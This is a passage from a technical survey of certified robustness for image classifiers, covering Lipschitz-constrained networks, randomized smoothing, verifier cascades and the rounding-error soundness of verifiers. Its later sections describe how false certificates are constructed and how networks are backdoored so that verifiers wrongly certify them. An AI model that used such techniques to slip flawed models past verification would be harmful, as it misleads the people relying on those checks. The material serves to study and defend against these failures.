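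For the small network from the earlier sections, this product happens to be exact. The first matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), stretches every vector by √2, and the output weights (−1, −1) have length √2, so L is 2. The margin at the centre is 2.5, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 2.5/2 = 1.25, which equals the true distance to the decision boundary. In the ℓ2 ball of radius 1, the margin is at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, while CROWN's lower bound was only 0.09.

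The product is tight here because the first matrix stretches all directions equally, but ordinary weight matrices don't. Suppose one layer multiplies x1 by 10 and x2 by 0.1, and the next multiplies x1 by 0.1 and x2 by 10. With a ReLU in between, the pair outputs ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2), which has constant 1, but the product of the norms is 100. Three such pairs in a row still have constant 1, but the product is a million. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call such estimates overly pessimistic, and Li and colleagues rank them as looser than even interval bounds for typical networks.

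A tighter estimate of the Lipschitz constant would still give an ordinary network small certified radii, because its margin can change very fast. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of ResNet-56, a standard convolutional network, around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image and reaches zero about 0.07 away. Any valid constant must therefore be at least about 146 (10.2/0.07), and no sound method can certify a radius above about 0.07. For the same image, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 gets a certified radius of about 0.24.

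### Networks built to have constant 1

If every layer has Lipschitz constant 1, the network does too. The difference between two of its scores then has constant √2 in the ℓ2 norm, because the attacker can raise one score while lowering the other. The certified radius is therefore the margin divided by √2.

Most such networks use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector and so avoid the uneven stretching that makes the product loose. There are several ways to obtain them:

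- A penalty in the training loss can pull each matrix W towards satisfying WᵀW = I. The result is only close to orthogonal, so the constant is not strictly 1.
- A formula can compute W from unconstrained parameters θ. One such formula is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is orthogonal for every θ. For a 2 × 2 matrix it is a rotation, and training adjusts the angle. After training, the program can usually store W and run the network at the ordinary speed.
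- The optimiser can start from an orthogonal matrix and take only steps that keep it orthogonal.

The ReLU activation maps all negative inputs to 0, which shrinks some differences between inputs. The network may then change more slowly than its Lipschitz constant allows, leaving smaller margins than it could have. Many Lipschitz networks instead take absolute values or sort neuron values within small groups.

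Convolutions are harder to handle. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all lengths only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel instead of learning filters, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

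A Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't help if the margins are tiny, so the training loss has to reward large ones. To certify radius ε, the network needs a margin above √2·ε. GloRo builds this requirement into the classification task by adding an extra class, whose score is the highest rival score plus √2·ε. If the network's original prediction still scores higher than the extra class, that prediction is certified at radius ε.

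The table gives certified errors on CIFAR-10 from Hu and colleagues' comparison of LipNeXt with earlier networks, including Cayley Large (2021) and BRONet (2025). The radii 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Some of the networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Test error | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
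| Cayley Large | 21 million | 25.4% | 38.6% | 53.6% | 67.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 15.0% | 26.8% | 41.2% | 56.7% |
| BRONet, artificial images | 68 million | 12.8% | 21.7% | 32.6% | 45.5% |
| LipNeXt, artificial images | 256 million | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.0% | 45.1% |
| LipNeXt, artificial images | 512 million | 7.3% | 18.3% | 31.4% | 44.2% |

At the largest radius, artificial images lowered the certified error of the 256-million-parameter network by 11.6 percentage points, and doubling the network's size lowered it by only another 0.9. The largest LipNeXt has a much lower ordinary error than BRONet, but its advantage shrinks to 1.3 points at a radius of 108/255.

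ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is much harder. Hu and colleagues trained a network of two billion parameters for each of two radii. At radius 36/255, the certified error was 58.8% and the ordinary test error was 43.0%. At radius 1, they were 77.6% and 59.0%. A BRONet with 86 million parameters, trained with artificial images, had already reached a certified error of 59.3% at 36/255. The improvement at radius 1 was larger, from 85.8% to 77.6%.

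These certificates hold with certainty if the computed constant is correct, but rounding errors can make it wrong (see "Combining image results into a test-set figure and checking it"). They can be loose, even for networks trained so that their outputs change slowly as the input changes. The crude bound in the previous section, which SDP-CROWN improved on, was a product of this kind.

### Smoothing a classifier with noise

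Randomized smoothing obtains a small Lipschitz constant without restricting the network. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) construct a smoothed classifier g from any base classifier f. For an image x, g returns the class that f is most likely to return when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added independently to each pixel value.

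Suppose f returns class A for a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above ½. If an attacker moves x by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the share of class A may fall. The certificate has to hold for the worst classifier that is consistent with p. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. After the move, the share of class A is

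Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This stays above ½, and g keeps its answer, as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, for example, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58.

As Brau and colleagues point out, this is also a Lipschitz certificate. For any f, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the image moves. It is positive when class A has a majority, so it serves as the margin, and dividing it by the Lipschitz constant 1/σ gives R.

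For the classifier with the flat boundary, R is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. A neural network's boundary is not flat, and the true distance may be larger than R. Cohen and colleagues attacked certified ImageNet images with a version of PGD. They found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the images and within twice the radius for 53%, so for at least that 53%, the certified radius is at least half the true distance.

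### Estimating the radius by sampling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certification program estimates it for each image:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate class.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence limit for p, which exceeds the true value with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
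4. If the limit is above ½, return the candidate class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

The second sample has to be new because the candidate was chosen as the most common class in the first, perhaps partly by luck. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the candidate class, the lower limit is about 0.989 and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.57, close to the 0.58 it would be if p were known to be 0.99. If the second sample had only 100 copies and 99 of them received the candidate class, the limit would be 0.911 and the radius 0.34.

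Sampling also caps the certified radius. Even if all n copies agree, p might be slightly below 1. Its lower limit is then α^(1/n), the value of p at which a unanimous result would have probability α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this limit is 0.999931, and Φ⁻¹(0.999931) = 3.81, so no image can have a certified radius above about 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is. The cap rises very slowly with more samples, from 3.2σ with 10,000 copies to 4.3σ with a million.

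A larger σ raises the ceiling but makes the noisy copies harder to classify. For σ = 0.25, the ceiling is 0.95, so the certified error at any larger ε is 100%. A curve of certified error against ε therefore usually shows the lowest error at each ε among several smoothed classifiers with different σ, and no single one of them achieves the whole curve.

Unlike the certificates from deterministic methods, these apply to g, not to the network f, which may remain easy to fool. They also hold only with high probability. For each image, the noise samples have at most a 0.001 chance of producing a false certificate, so the expected number of false certificates in a test set of 10,000 images is at most 10, or 0.1 percentage points of certified error.

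Predicting with g also requires sampling. The program classifies noisy copies of the input and abstains if the leading class is not clearly ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker could cause more abstentions by moving an image to a point in its certified ball where the correct class has only just over half the votes. The certificate guarantees that g's true prediction stays the same throughout the ball, but the program can still abstain.

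### From 49% to 74% on ImageNet

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which is a certified error of 51%. No other certification method had worked on full-resolution ImageNet at the time. A perturbation of that size could change a single pixel value by about 127 grey levels, or a thousand values by about 4 levels each.

They trained their base classifier on noisy images, since a network trained only on clean images fails on noisy copies. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids retraining by placing a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The same guarantee applies because the denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier.

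Diffusion models, which are trained to predict the noise in images at many noise levels, turned out to be much better denoisers. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier and certified 71% of images at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points more than any earlier method. The method picks the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ, then predicts the noise and subtracts it all at once instead of over the usual long series of small steps.

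The noise prediction is never perfect, so the classifier receives the clean image plus σ times the prediction error, and such images can look unlike anything in its training data. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) therefore search for noise that makes the denoised image especially hard to classify and train the classifier on the result. They certified 74% of images at radius 0.5. Their comparison includes the method of Carlini and colleagues with a classifier trained on ordinary denoised images. The table shows certified errors at four ℓ2 radii.

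| Method | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 51% | 63% | 81% | 88% | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues, retrained classifier | 32% | 41% | 61% | 78% | 100 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 26% | 36% | 60% | 71% | 100 |

With 100 images, the standard error of each figure in the last two rows is 4 to 5 percentage points, so the 6-point lead at radius 0.5 is weak evidence. The gap to 2019 is far too large to be chance. (The summary table in the 2019 paper lists σ = 0.5 for radius 2. With 100,000 copies the ceiling for that σ is 1.9, so this is probably a misprint for σ = 1.)

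At radius 1, the best LipNeXt has a certified error of 77.6%, compared with the 36% for smoothing. Smoothing can use large pretrained networks as they are, whereas a Lipschitz network must be trained with a constraint on every layer. The difference is smaller on CIFAR-10, where Hedayatnia and colleagues report a certified error of 37.2% at radius 0.5 on 500 images, and LipNeXt has 44.2% at the slightly smaller radius of 0.42.

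### ℓ∞ balls in high dimension

All these radii are in the ℓ2 norm, and they give only weak guarantees in ℓ∞. An ℓ2 certificate covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε only if its radius is at least ε√d, the distance from the ball's center to its corners, where d is the number of pixel values in the image.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55, and an ℓ∞ bound of ε = 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, √d is 388 and the required radius is 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, σ would have to be at least 3.2 to certify that radius, which is more than three times the range from black to white. Even a change of one grey level requires a radius of 1.52. Hedayatnia and colleagues report a certified error of 44% at radius 1.5, so their certified error for a change of one grey level is at least 44%.

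A better analysis of the same samples can't avoid this loss. Cohen and colleagues prove that for every perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same class probabilities whose smoothed prediction the perturbation changes. So the set that Gaussian noise can certify from these probabilities is exactly an ℓ2 ball, and the corners are outside it. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms.

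Higher resolution does allow a classifier to tolerate more noise. When an image has 16 times as many pixels, averaging them in blocks of 16 reduces the noise by a factor of 4, so the classifier can tolerate about 4 times the σ. Since √d also grows by a factor of 4, higher resolution alone doesn't improve the ℓ∞ result, but it need not make it worse.

The ℓ2 certificates of Lipschitz networks lose the same factor. LipNeXt's ℓ2 radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10 covers an ℓ∞ ball with a radius of just under 2 grey levels. For larger ℓ∞ balls, deterministic verifiers that work with the ℓ∞ ball directly are usually better (see "How close certified error comes to attack error, and at what cost").

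### The cost of sampling

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on one graphics card from 2018. At that speed, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *RRISE* that the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 hours. A diffusion model adds computation because every noisy copy must pass through it as well as the classifier. This is probably why such papers test so few images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250, and Hedayatnia and colleagues also cut the number of noisy copies to 10,000.

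Some methods stop sampling early or use fewer samples on easy images. Park and colleagues instead train a second network to predict from the clean image what share of noisy copies would receive each class. They compare its predictions with bounds computed from samples on a held-out set of images and derive a single safety margin, which they subtract from every later prediction before computing the radius. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling with up to 10,000 copies. The preparation takes enough computation that the method saves computation overall only after about 100,000 images, so ordinary sampling requires less for a single pass over a test set of 10,000 images.

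The guarantee is also weaker. In ordinary smoothing, the probability of a false certificate is at most 0.001 for each image. The surrogate's failure rate is an average over images drawn from the same source as the held-out set, so failures could be concentrated on particular kinds of image. The certificate also still applies to g, not to the surrogate. If an attacker alters an image within the certified radius, g's prediction stays the same, but the surrogate is an ordinary network and its prediction may change.

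## Combining image results into a test-set figure and checking it

Computing a certified error for a whole test set usually takes several programs. The fastest runs first, and the slower ones process only the images that the faster ones couldn't resolve. The result is a valid upper bound as long as every certificate is true, but rounding errors can make a certificate false.

### The pipeline

For a fixed norm and ε, the usual procedure is as follows:

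1. Run the network on every test image and count each misclassified image as an error.
2. Attack the remaining images, for example with PGD, and count each successful attack as an error.
3. Run the cheapest verifier on the images that are left.
4. Pass the images without a certificate to a slower and tighter verifier, and repeat until the last one, often a complete verifier with a time limit.
5. Count every image that still has no certificate as an error, whether the bound was too loose, the time ran out or the program crashed.
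6. Divide the number of errors by the size of the test set.

Running the attack before the verifier saves time, because a slow verifier might otherwise use its whole time limit on each image the attack removes. It doesn't change the certified error, since no sound verifier could have certified those images. It also gives the attack error.

In the test set of 1,000 images from the first section, 40 are misclassified and 180 are successfully attacked, which leaves 780 to verify. If a fast verifier needs 1 second per image and certifies 500 of these, 280 remain for a slower one. If the slower one needs 60 seconds per image and certifies 150, 130 remain for a complete verifier, which has a limit of 300 seconds per image and certifies 50. Together, the three verifiers take at most 780 + 16,800 + 39,000 seconds, or about 16 hours. Running the complete verifier on all 1,000 images could take 83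 hours.

Suppose that, of 1,000 test images, 220 are known errors and 80 are undecided when the verifier reaches its time limit. The certified error is 30%, because undecided images count as errors. Leaving them out would give 220/920, or 24%, which is not an upper bound because all 80 might have adversarial examples. Certified error therefore depends on the time limit and the hardware. A longer limit can lower the certified error but not raise it, and a shorter one can loosen the bound, but the bound remains valid.

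### Why verifiers can be mixed

A certificate is a fact about a network and an image, whichever verifier proved it, so results from several verifiers can be combined. If every verifier is sound, every image that at least one of them certifies is robust, so the combined certified share is at least as high as that of the best single verifier. Different verifiers can also handle different rival classes of the same image, since the image is robust once some sound method has proved a positive lower bound on the margin over each rival class.

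All the certificates must apply to the same network and cover the same ball. A certificate from randomized smoothing can't be combined with the others, because it applies to the smoothed classifier, not the network itself. A single unsound verifier can also invalidate the result, because the pipeline stops checking an image once it has a certificate, so no later verifier would catch a false one.

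Maleki, Adibi and colleagues measured the savings on two MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons each. One was trained with a penalty on its gradient, and the other was trained using Wong and Kolter's linear bound. The cascade ran that linear bound first, then a semidefinite relaxation. The table shows certified errors at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, with mean times per image in brackets.

| Method | Trained with gradient penalty | Trained for the linear bound |
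|---|---|---|
| Linear bound alone | 58% | 18% |
| Semidefinite relaxation alone | 12% (329 min) | 12% (329 min) |
| Cascade | 12% (191 min) | 12% (59 min) |
| Cascade, adding constraints in steps | 12% (134 min) | 12% (42 min) |
| Cascade in steps, skipping weak constraints | 12% (111 min) | 12% (35 min) |

The plain cascade saves 42% of the time on one network and 82% on the other. These percentages equal the shares of images that the linear bound certifies, because the calculation treats the time to compute that bound as zero. The saving therefore depends on how well the linear bound works on the network.

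The stepwise versions first solve the semidefinite problem without some of its constraints, which is faster but gives a looser bound, and restore the constraints only if the image remains uncertified. On the network trained with the gradient penalty, a version with some constraints omitted reached the same 12% in 152 minutes per image. Using that version alone would have cut the time by 54%, while the two stepwise procedures without the linear bound cut it by 30% and 42%. At radius 0.25, adding constraints in steps took 206 minutes, compared with 156 for solving the full problem once, probably because most images failed the loose versions and went through every step.

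The first section's example, in which a cascade raised the certified share from 22% to 36%, comes from this network and radius. The linear bound alone certified 14% of the images, which is exactly the increase, so no image had a certificate from both methods. This would be surprising if the semidefinite solver had always converged.

The paper doesn't state the number of test images. Every certified percentage is an even whole number, which would fit a sample of 50. At 329 minutes each, 50 images take about 11 days, and the full MNIST test set would take more than six years.

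### From the tested images to new ones

On the tested images, certified error needs no statistics. If the certificates are true, the robust error on those images can't be higher. For new images from the same source it is only an estimate, and its uncertainty depends on the sample size. If the verifier certifies a share p of n randomly chosen images, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n)

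When 60% of images are certified, the 95% margin of sampling error is about ±14 percentage points for 50 images, ±7 for 200, ±3 for 1,000 and ±1 for 10,000. A certified error of 40% on 200 images is therefore consistent with a certified error between 33% and 47% on a very large set.

Comparisons between verifiers on the same images are more reliable than these intervals suggest. If one verifier certifies every image the other does, plus 12 more out of 200, it is certainly better on those 200 images. Chance affects only how large the gain would be on other images.

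The interval is also misleading if someone used the test set to choose the network. Training a network to be certifiable involves many settings, and each combination gives a different certified error. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that most papers in this area don't disclose how they chose their settings. One benchmark used a grid search with up to 250 evaluations.

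Suppose 250 networks all have a true certified error of 40%, and someone tests each on 10,000 images and reports the lowest result. If the sampling errors were independent, the reported figure would be about 38.6%, or about 30% with only 200 images. In practice, the underestimate should be smaller, because networks tested on the same images tend to fail on the same ones. The usual remedy is to choose the settings on images held out from the training set and use the test set only once.

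Choosing a verifier on the test set is harmless because, for a fixed network, every sound verifier gives an upper bound on the same robust error, so the lowest bound is still valid. Choosing a network on the test set biases the result, because robust error varies between networks and the search favours those that happen to do well on the test images.

### One perturbation for all images

Certified error is defined for an attacker who can compute a new perturbation for each image. Some attackers instead add the same perturbation, called a universal perturbation, to every image. They can compute it in advance, or they can choose a pattern and train a network to react to it, in which case the pattern is called a backdoor trigger.

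If no perturbation in the ball changes the prediction for an image, then a universal perturbation, which is the same for every image, can't change it either. Ordinary certified error is therefore an upper bound on the error from a universal perturbation, but it can be very loose. Suppose a classifier takes a single number and predicts one class above 0 and another below. The two test inputs are 0.5 and −0.5, and the attacker can move each by up to 1. The attacker can fool the classifier on either input, so robust error is 100%. But the two attacks need opposite directions, so a universal perturbation causes at most 50% error.

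Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) derive a tighter bound in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*. They use auto_LiRPA to compute a linear lower bound a·δ + b on each margin, where δ is the perturbation. They then search for the single δ that leaves the fewest images with positive lower bounds on all their margins, whereas the ordinary method minimises each bound separately. In the example, the margins are 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ. Minimising them separately gives −0.5 for both and certifies neither input, but for any shared δ at least one of them is positive.

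The search is a mixed-integer programme, a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. It has one 0/1 variable for each image and one for each of that image's rival classes, so 200 images with ten classes need 2,000 such variables. This number doesn't depend on the network's size, because the linear bounds summarise the network.

A universal perturbation is meant to work on images that the attacker hasn't seen, so Zeng and colleagues also prove a bound for the whole population. With probability at least 1 − ξ over the choice of n test images, accuracy under any shared perturbation in the ball is at least the certified accuracy on the test images minus t, where t solves

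(1 + 4t)·ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n)·ln(1/ξ)

At 95% confidence, t is about 9 percentage points for 200 images and 1.2 points for 10,000.

### How a certificate can be false

Most verifiers analyse a network that computes with real numbers, but a deployed network rounds after almost every operation. The common float32 format keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. It rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. In float64, which keeps 53 binary digits, the same expression gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

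Rounding can cause a false certificate in two ways. It can push the verifier's bound above zero when the true bound is below zero. It can also change how the deployed network classifies some input in the ball, even when the verifier is right about the real-number network.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, constructed false certificates for MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained on attacked images, with ℓ∞ perturbations. Their method has three steps:

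1. Dim a natural image until MIPVerify only just certifies it. Multiplying its brightness by a factor less than 10⁻⁷ smaller would lose the certificate.
2. Use MIPVerify to find an image in the ball whose margin is almost as low as possible. This margin is positive but close to zero.
3. Change small patches of that image at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, keeping changes that lower the margin, until the network misclassifies it.

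The last step works because such tiny changes affect the output mainly through rounding. In one test, the scores moved erratically even though no ReLU switched on or off. Jia and Rinard found false certificates for each of five ways the software library PyTorch can compute a convolution. They had to search separately for each one because the implementations round differently.

These failures prove that MIPVerify is unsound for deployed networks, but they are weak evidence that a typical certified error is wrong. The dimmed images aren't in the test set, and the search placed them extremely close to the limit of what MIPVerify could certify, where very few ordinary images are likely to be. Jia and Rinard also caused CROWN to give wrong results, but they had to alter the network to do so.

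An attacker who supplies the network can do more damage. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, writes that Zombori and colleagues built backdoored networks in 2021 and that a complete verifier reported them to be robust even for inputs that triggered the backdoor. The attack exploited rounding in the verifier's mixed-integer solver. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that sound verifiers based on bound propagation don't have this particular weakness.

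Their own attack also works against those verifiers. The trigger for their backdoors is the environment the network runs in, such as the number format or the order of additions, so the input image doesn't need to contain anything unusual. A sum such as 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can act as the switch. It is 1 in exact arithmetic, and also in float64 if the two large numbers cancel first. If the program adds the 1 to 2⁵³ first, the sum is 0. A verifier that cancels the large numbers first computes the range [1, 1], which is correct for the real-number network but excludes the 0 that the deployed network computes. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may add them in a different order each time.

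Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis and its variants have this problem, and report that their backdoors misled every verifier they tested. A backdoor can flip the predicted class for most inputs, so the deployed network could fail on nearly every image that the verifier certifies. More precise arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because it would only describe the real-number network more accurately.

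### False certificates from a verified program

Lipschitz certificates are usually loose. The certified radius can be well below the true safe distance, which leaves some room for rounding error. Murray tested whether this makes them safer from rounding, using a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The proof assumes that the network itself uses real arithmetic. All the experiments used ℓ2 balls.

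A first search placed inputs very close to the network's decision boundary. It found 30 false certificates for each of three float32 networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Their radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. When the networks ran in float16, which keeps only 11 binary digits, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

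An attack on the certified test images found no false certificates at the radii normally used for these networks (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141). Float32 rounding error is therefore probably negligible for networks that nobody has tampered with, although the attack could have missed some false certificates.

Murray then altered the networks. In the MNIST network, he added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But float32 numbers just below a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding erases small differences between neurons before the subtraction. The rounding error in the output grew by about six orders of magnitude, but test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%.

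The verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST images, but an attack showed that 24 of these certificates were false. With larger constants, the attack found 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. Removing the false CIFAR-10 certificates could raise the certified error by up to 3.7 percentage points. The true effect may be larger because the attack can miss adversarial examples.

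### Remedies and what they cost

Outward rounding keeps the verifier's own rounding errors from invalidating its bounds. After each operation, the verifier rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so the computed range always contains the exact one. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 verification competition, does this. The resulting bounds are valid for the network evaluated in exact arithmetic, but outward rounding alone doesn't account for rounding errors in the deployed network.

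Murray's certifier covers both. It computes a limit on how far rounding can move a margin, and certifies an image only if, for every rival class,

computed margin − L·ε − E_centre − E_ball > 0

L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. E_centre allows for rounding at the image itself, where the computed margin may be larger than the true one. E_ball allows for rounding at the attacker's input, where the deployed network might compute a margin that is too small.

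The program finds these limits layer by layer. If D is the largest possible deviation after one layer, the deviation after the next layer is at most αD + β. The factor α is close to that next layer's spectral norm, and β is the new rounding error, which grows with the size of the numbers and the length of the sums. The limit holds for any order of addition, so it should also stop a backdoor that depends only on that order. The limit doesn't cover hardware that departs from the standard rounding rules.

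The table shows certified errors for Murray's method and for DeepPoly, which adds a rounding allowance to each product in its calculation. EMNIST is a larger collection of handwritten characters, here with 47 classes. For the third column, the program ran the network in float64 as well and measured how far the float32 values differed from the float64 ones, which gives a tighter limit than assuming the worst case.

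| Test set | Lipschitz, real arithmetic | Lipschitz, float32 | Lipschitz, float32 with measurements | DeepPoly, real arithmetic | DeepPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.7% | 2.9% | 9.5% |
| Fashion MNIST | 20.5% | 21.5% | 20.9% | 50.6% | 99.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 83.0% | 72.5% | 58.7% | 99.98% |
| EMNIST | 28.8% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 45.5% | 100% |

The DeepPoly columns use the largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside the ℓ2 ball, so they show how rounding affects DeepPoly but can't be used to judge which method is better. Accounting for rounding removes nearly all of DeepPoly's certifications on three of the four test sets. Murray also ran a version that deliberately undercounted the rounding, and its certified error was still 97% on CIFAR-10 and 82.5% on Fashion MNIST.

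With the Lipschitz method, accounting for rounding errors substantially reduces certified accuracy only on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the Euclidean length of the input, while the margin that certification already requires grows with the radius. CIFAR-10 images have many pixel values, so their length is large, about 207 times the certified radius. For a network with the same architecture trained on handwritten characters, the ratio was 35 and certified accuracy fell only slightly.

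Rounding has almost no effect on certification when the deployed network runs in float64. Both tools certified exactly the images that they certified in real arithmetic. In float16, neither tool certified any images. The standard estimate of the relative rounding error in float16 is about 150% for a sum over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

Exact arithmetic makes machine-checked certification slow because the fractions grow longer with every multiplication. Computing the spectral norms this way takes tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray computes them in float64 and adds a proven limit on the rounding error, which takes 20 seconds for the whole network. Each image then takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. The machine-checked proof covers the mathematics but not the Python program that implements it, so a programming mistake could still produce a false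 certificate.

Test cases with known adversarial examples can catch such mistakes, because any certificate for one of them proves that the verifier is unsound. Murray ran the new certifier on all the false certificates from the earlier searches, and it rejected every one. On the altered networks, it certified no images at the usual radii, so those networks have a certified error of 100%. Passing such a test doesn't prove that a verifier is sound, because the test covers only the kinds of failure that someone has thought of.

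Another check is to run the network on sample inputs and see whether the neurons' values stay within the verifier's bounds. ACT, another verifier in the 2026 competition, does this automatically.

Most leading verifiers have none of these protections against rounding. Murray lists alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT among those that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. The certified errors they compute are therefore proven only for an idealised network. For an ordinary float32 network the difference is likely to be very small, but a network from an untrusted source needs a verifier that accounts for rounding.

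### How the 2026 competition checks answers

The annual verification competition VNN-COMP runs many verifiers on the same problems, which makes it possible to detect wrong answers. Under the rules described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a problem consists of a network, a property such as robustness on one image, and a time limit. The time limits for a set of related problems can total at most six hours, which allows 3.6 minutes each for 100 images.

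A verifier gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, and 0 points if it runs out of time, crashes or returns "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the verifier that reported a proof loses 150 points. If no verifier finds a counterexample, a false proof can still earn 10 points, so the competition can expose unsound verifiers without certifying that the others are sound.

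Checking a counterexample also involves rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the problem's limits by no more than a small tolerance. This effectively enlarged the perturbation ball, so one verifier could correctly prove the original ball safe while another submitted an accepted counterexample from just outside it.

In 2026, the input must lie within the limits exactly. The organisers ignore the outputs that the verifier reports and run the network themselves with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime. The result depends on these outputs:

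| Outputs in the organisers' run | Points for the counterexample | Penalty for a verifier that reported a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Violate the property exactly | 10 | 150 |
| Violate it only if a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed | 10 | none |

The tolerance protects verifiers whose calculations round slightly differently from the organisers' program. A counterexample accepted only because of the tolerance might not be real, so it can't be used against other verifiers.

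Some borderline cases remain because the organisers' run also uses floating-point arithmetic and could compute a negative margin where the exact margin is slightly positive. A verifier that correctly analyses the real-number network would then lose 150 points. Fixing the software version makes the result repeatable on the same hardware, but a different program or processor might give a different result.

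## How close certified error comes to attack error, and at what cost

The gap between attack error and certified error depends heavily on the network's training. It can be a few percentage points or less for a network trained to be certifiable, but it can exceed 70 points for one trained only to resist attacks, even with a leading verifier.

### The gap under three kinds of training

Ordinary training minimises the loss on unaltered images. Adversarial training minimises the loss on images that an attack such as PGD has just altered, so the network learns to resist that attack. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation ball, or a mixture that includes such a bound.

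The table compares networks trained in these three ways, all in the ℓ∞ norm. The MNIST rows repeat results by Salman and colleagues, with PGD as the attack and an exact solver as the verifier. The other rows come from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, in which De Palma (2026) trained seven-layer convolutional networks in two ways. The attack in these rows is AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that counts an image as an error if any of them succeeds. The verifier is OVAL, which uses branch and bound with a limit of ten minutes per image. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and downscaled ImageNet has 1,000, both with images of 64 × 64 pixels.

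| Training | Test set and ε | Test error | Attack error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MNIST, 0.05 | 2.1% | 53.4% | 94.0% |
| Adversarial | MNIST, 0.05 | 1.6% | 6.1% | 11.4% |
| Adversarial | MNIST, 0.1 | 3.3% | 15.9% | 34.4% |
| Adversarial | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 11.8% | 26.7% | 98.8% |
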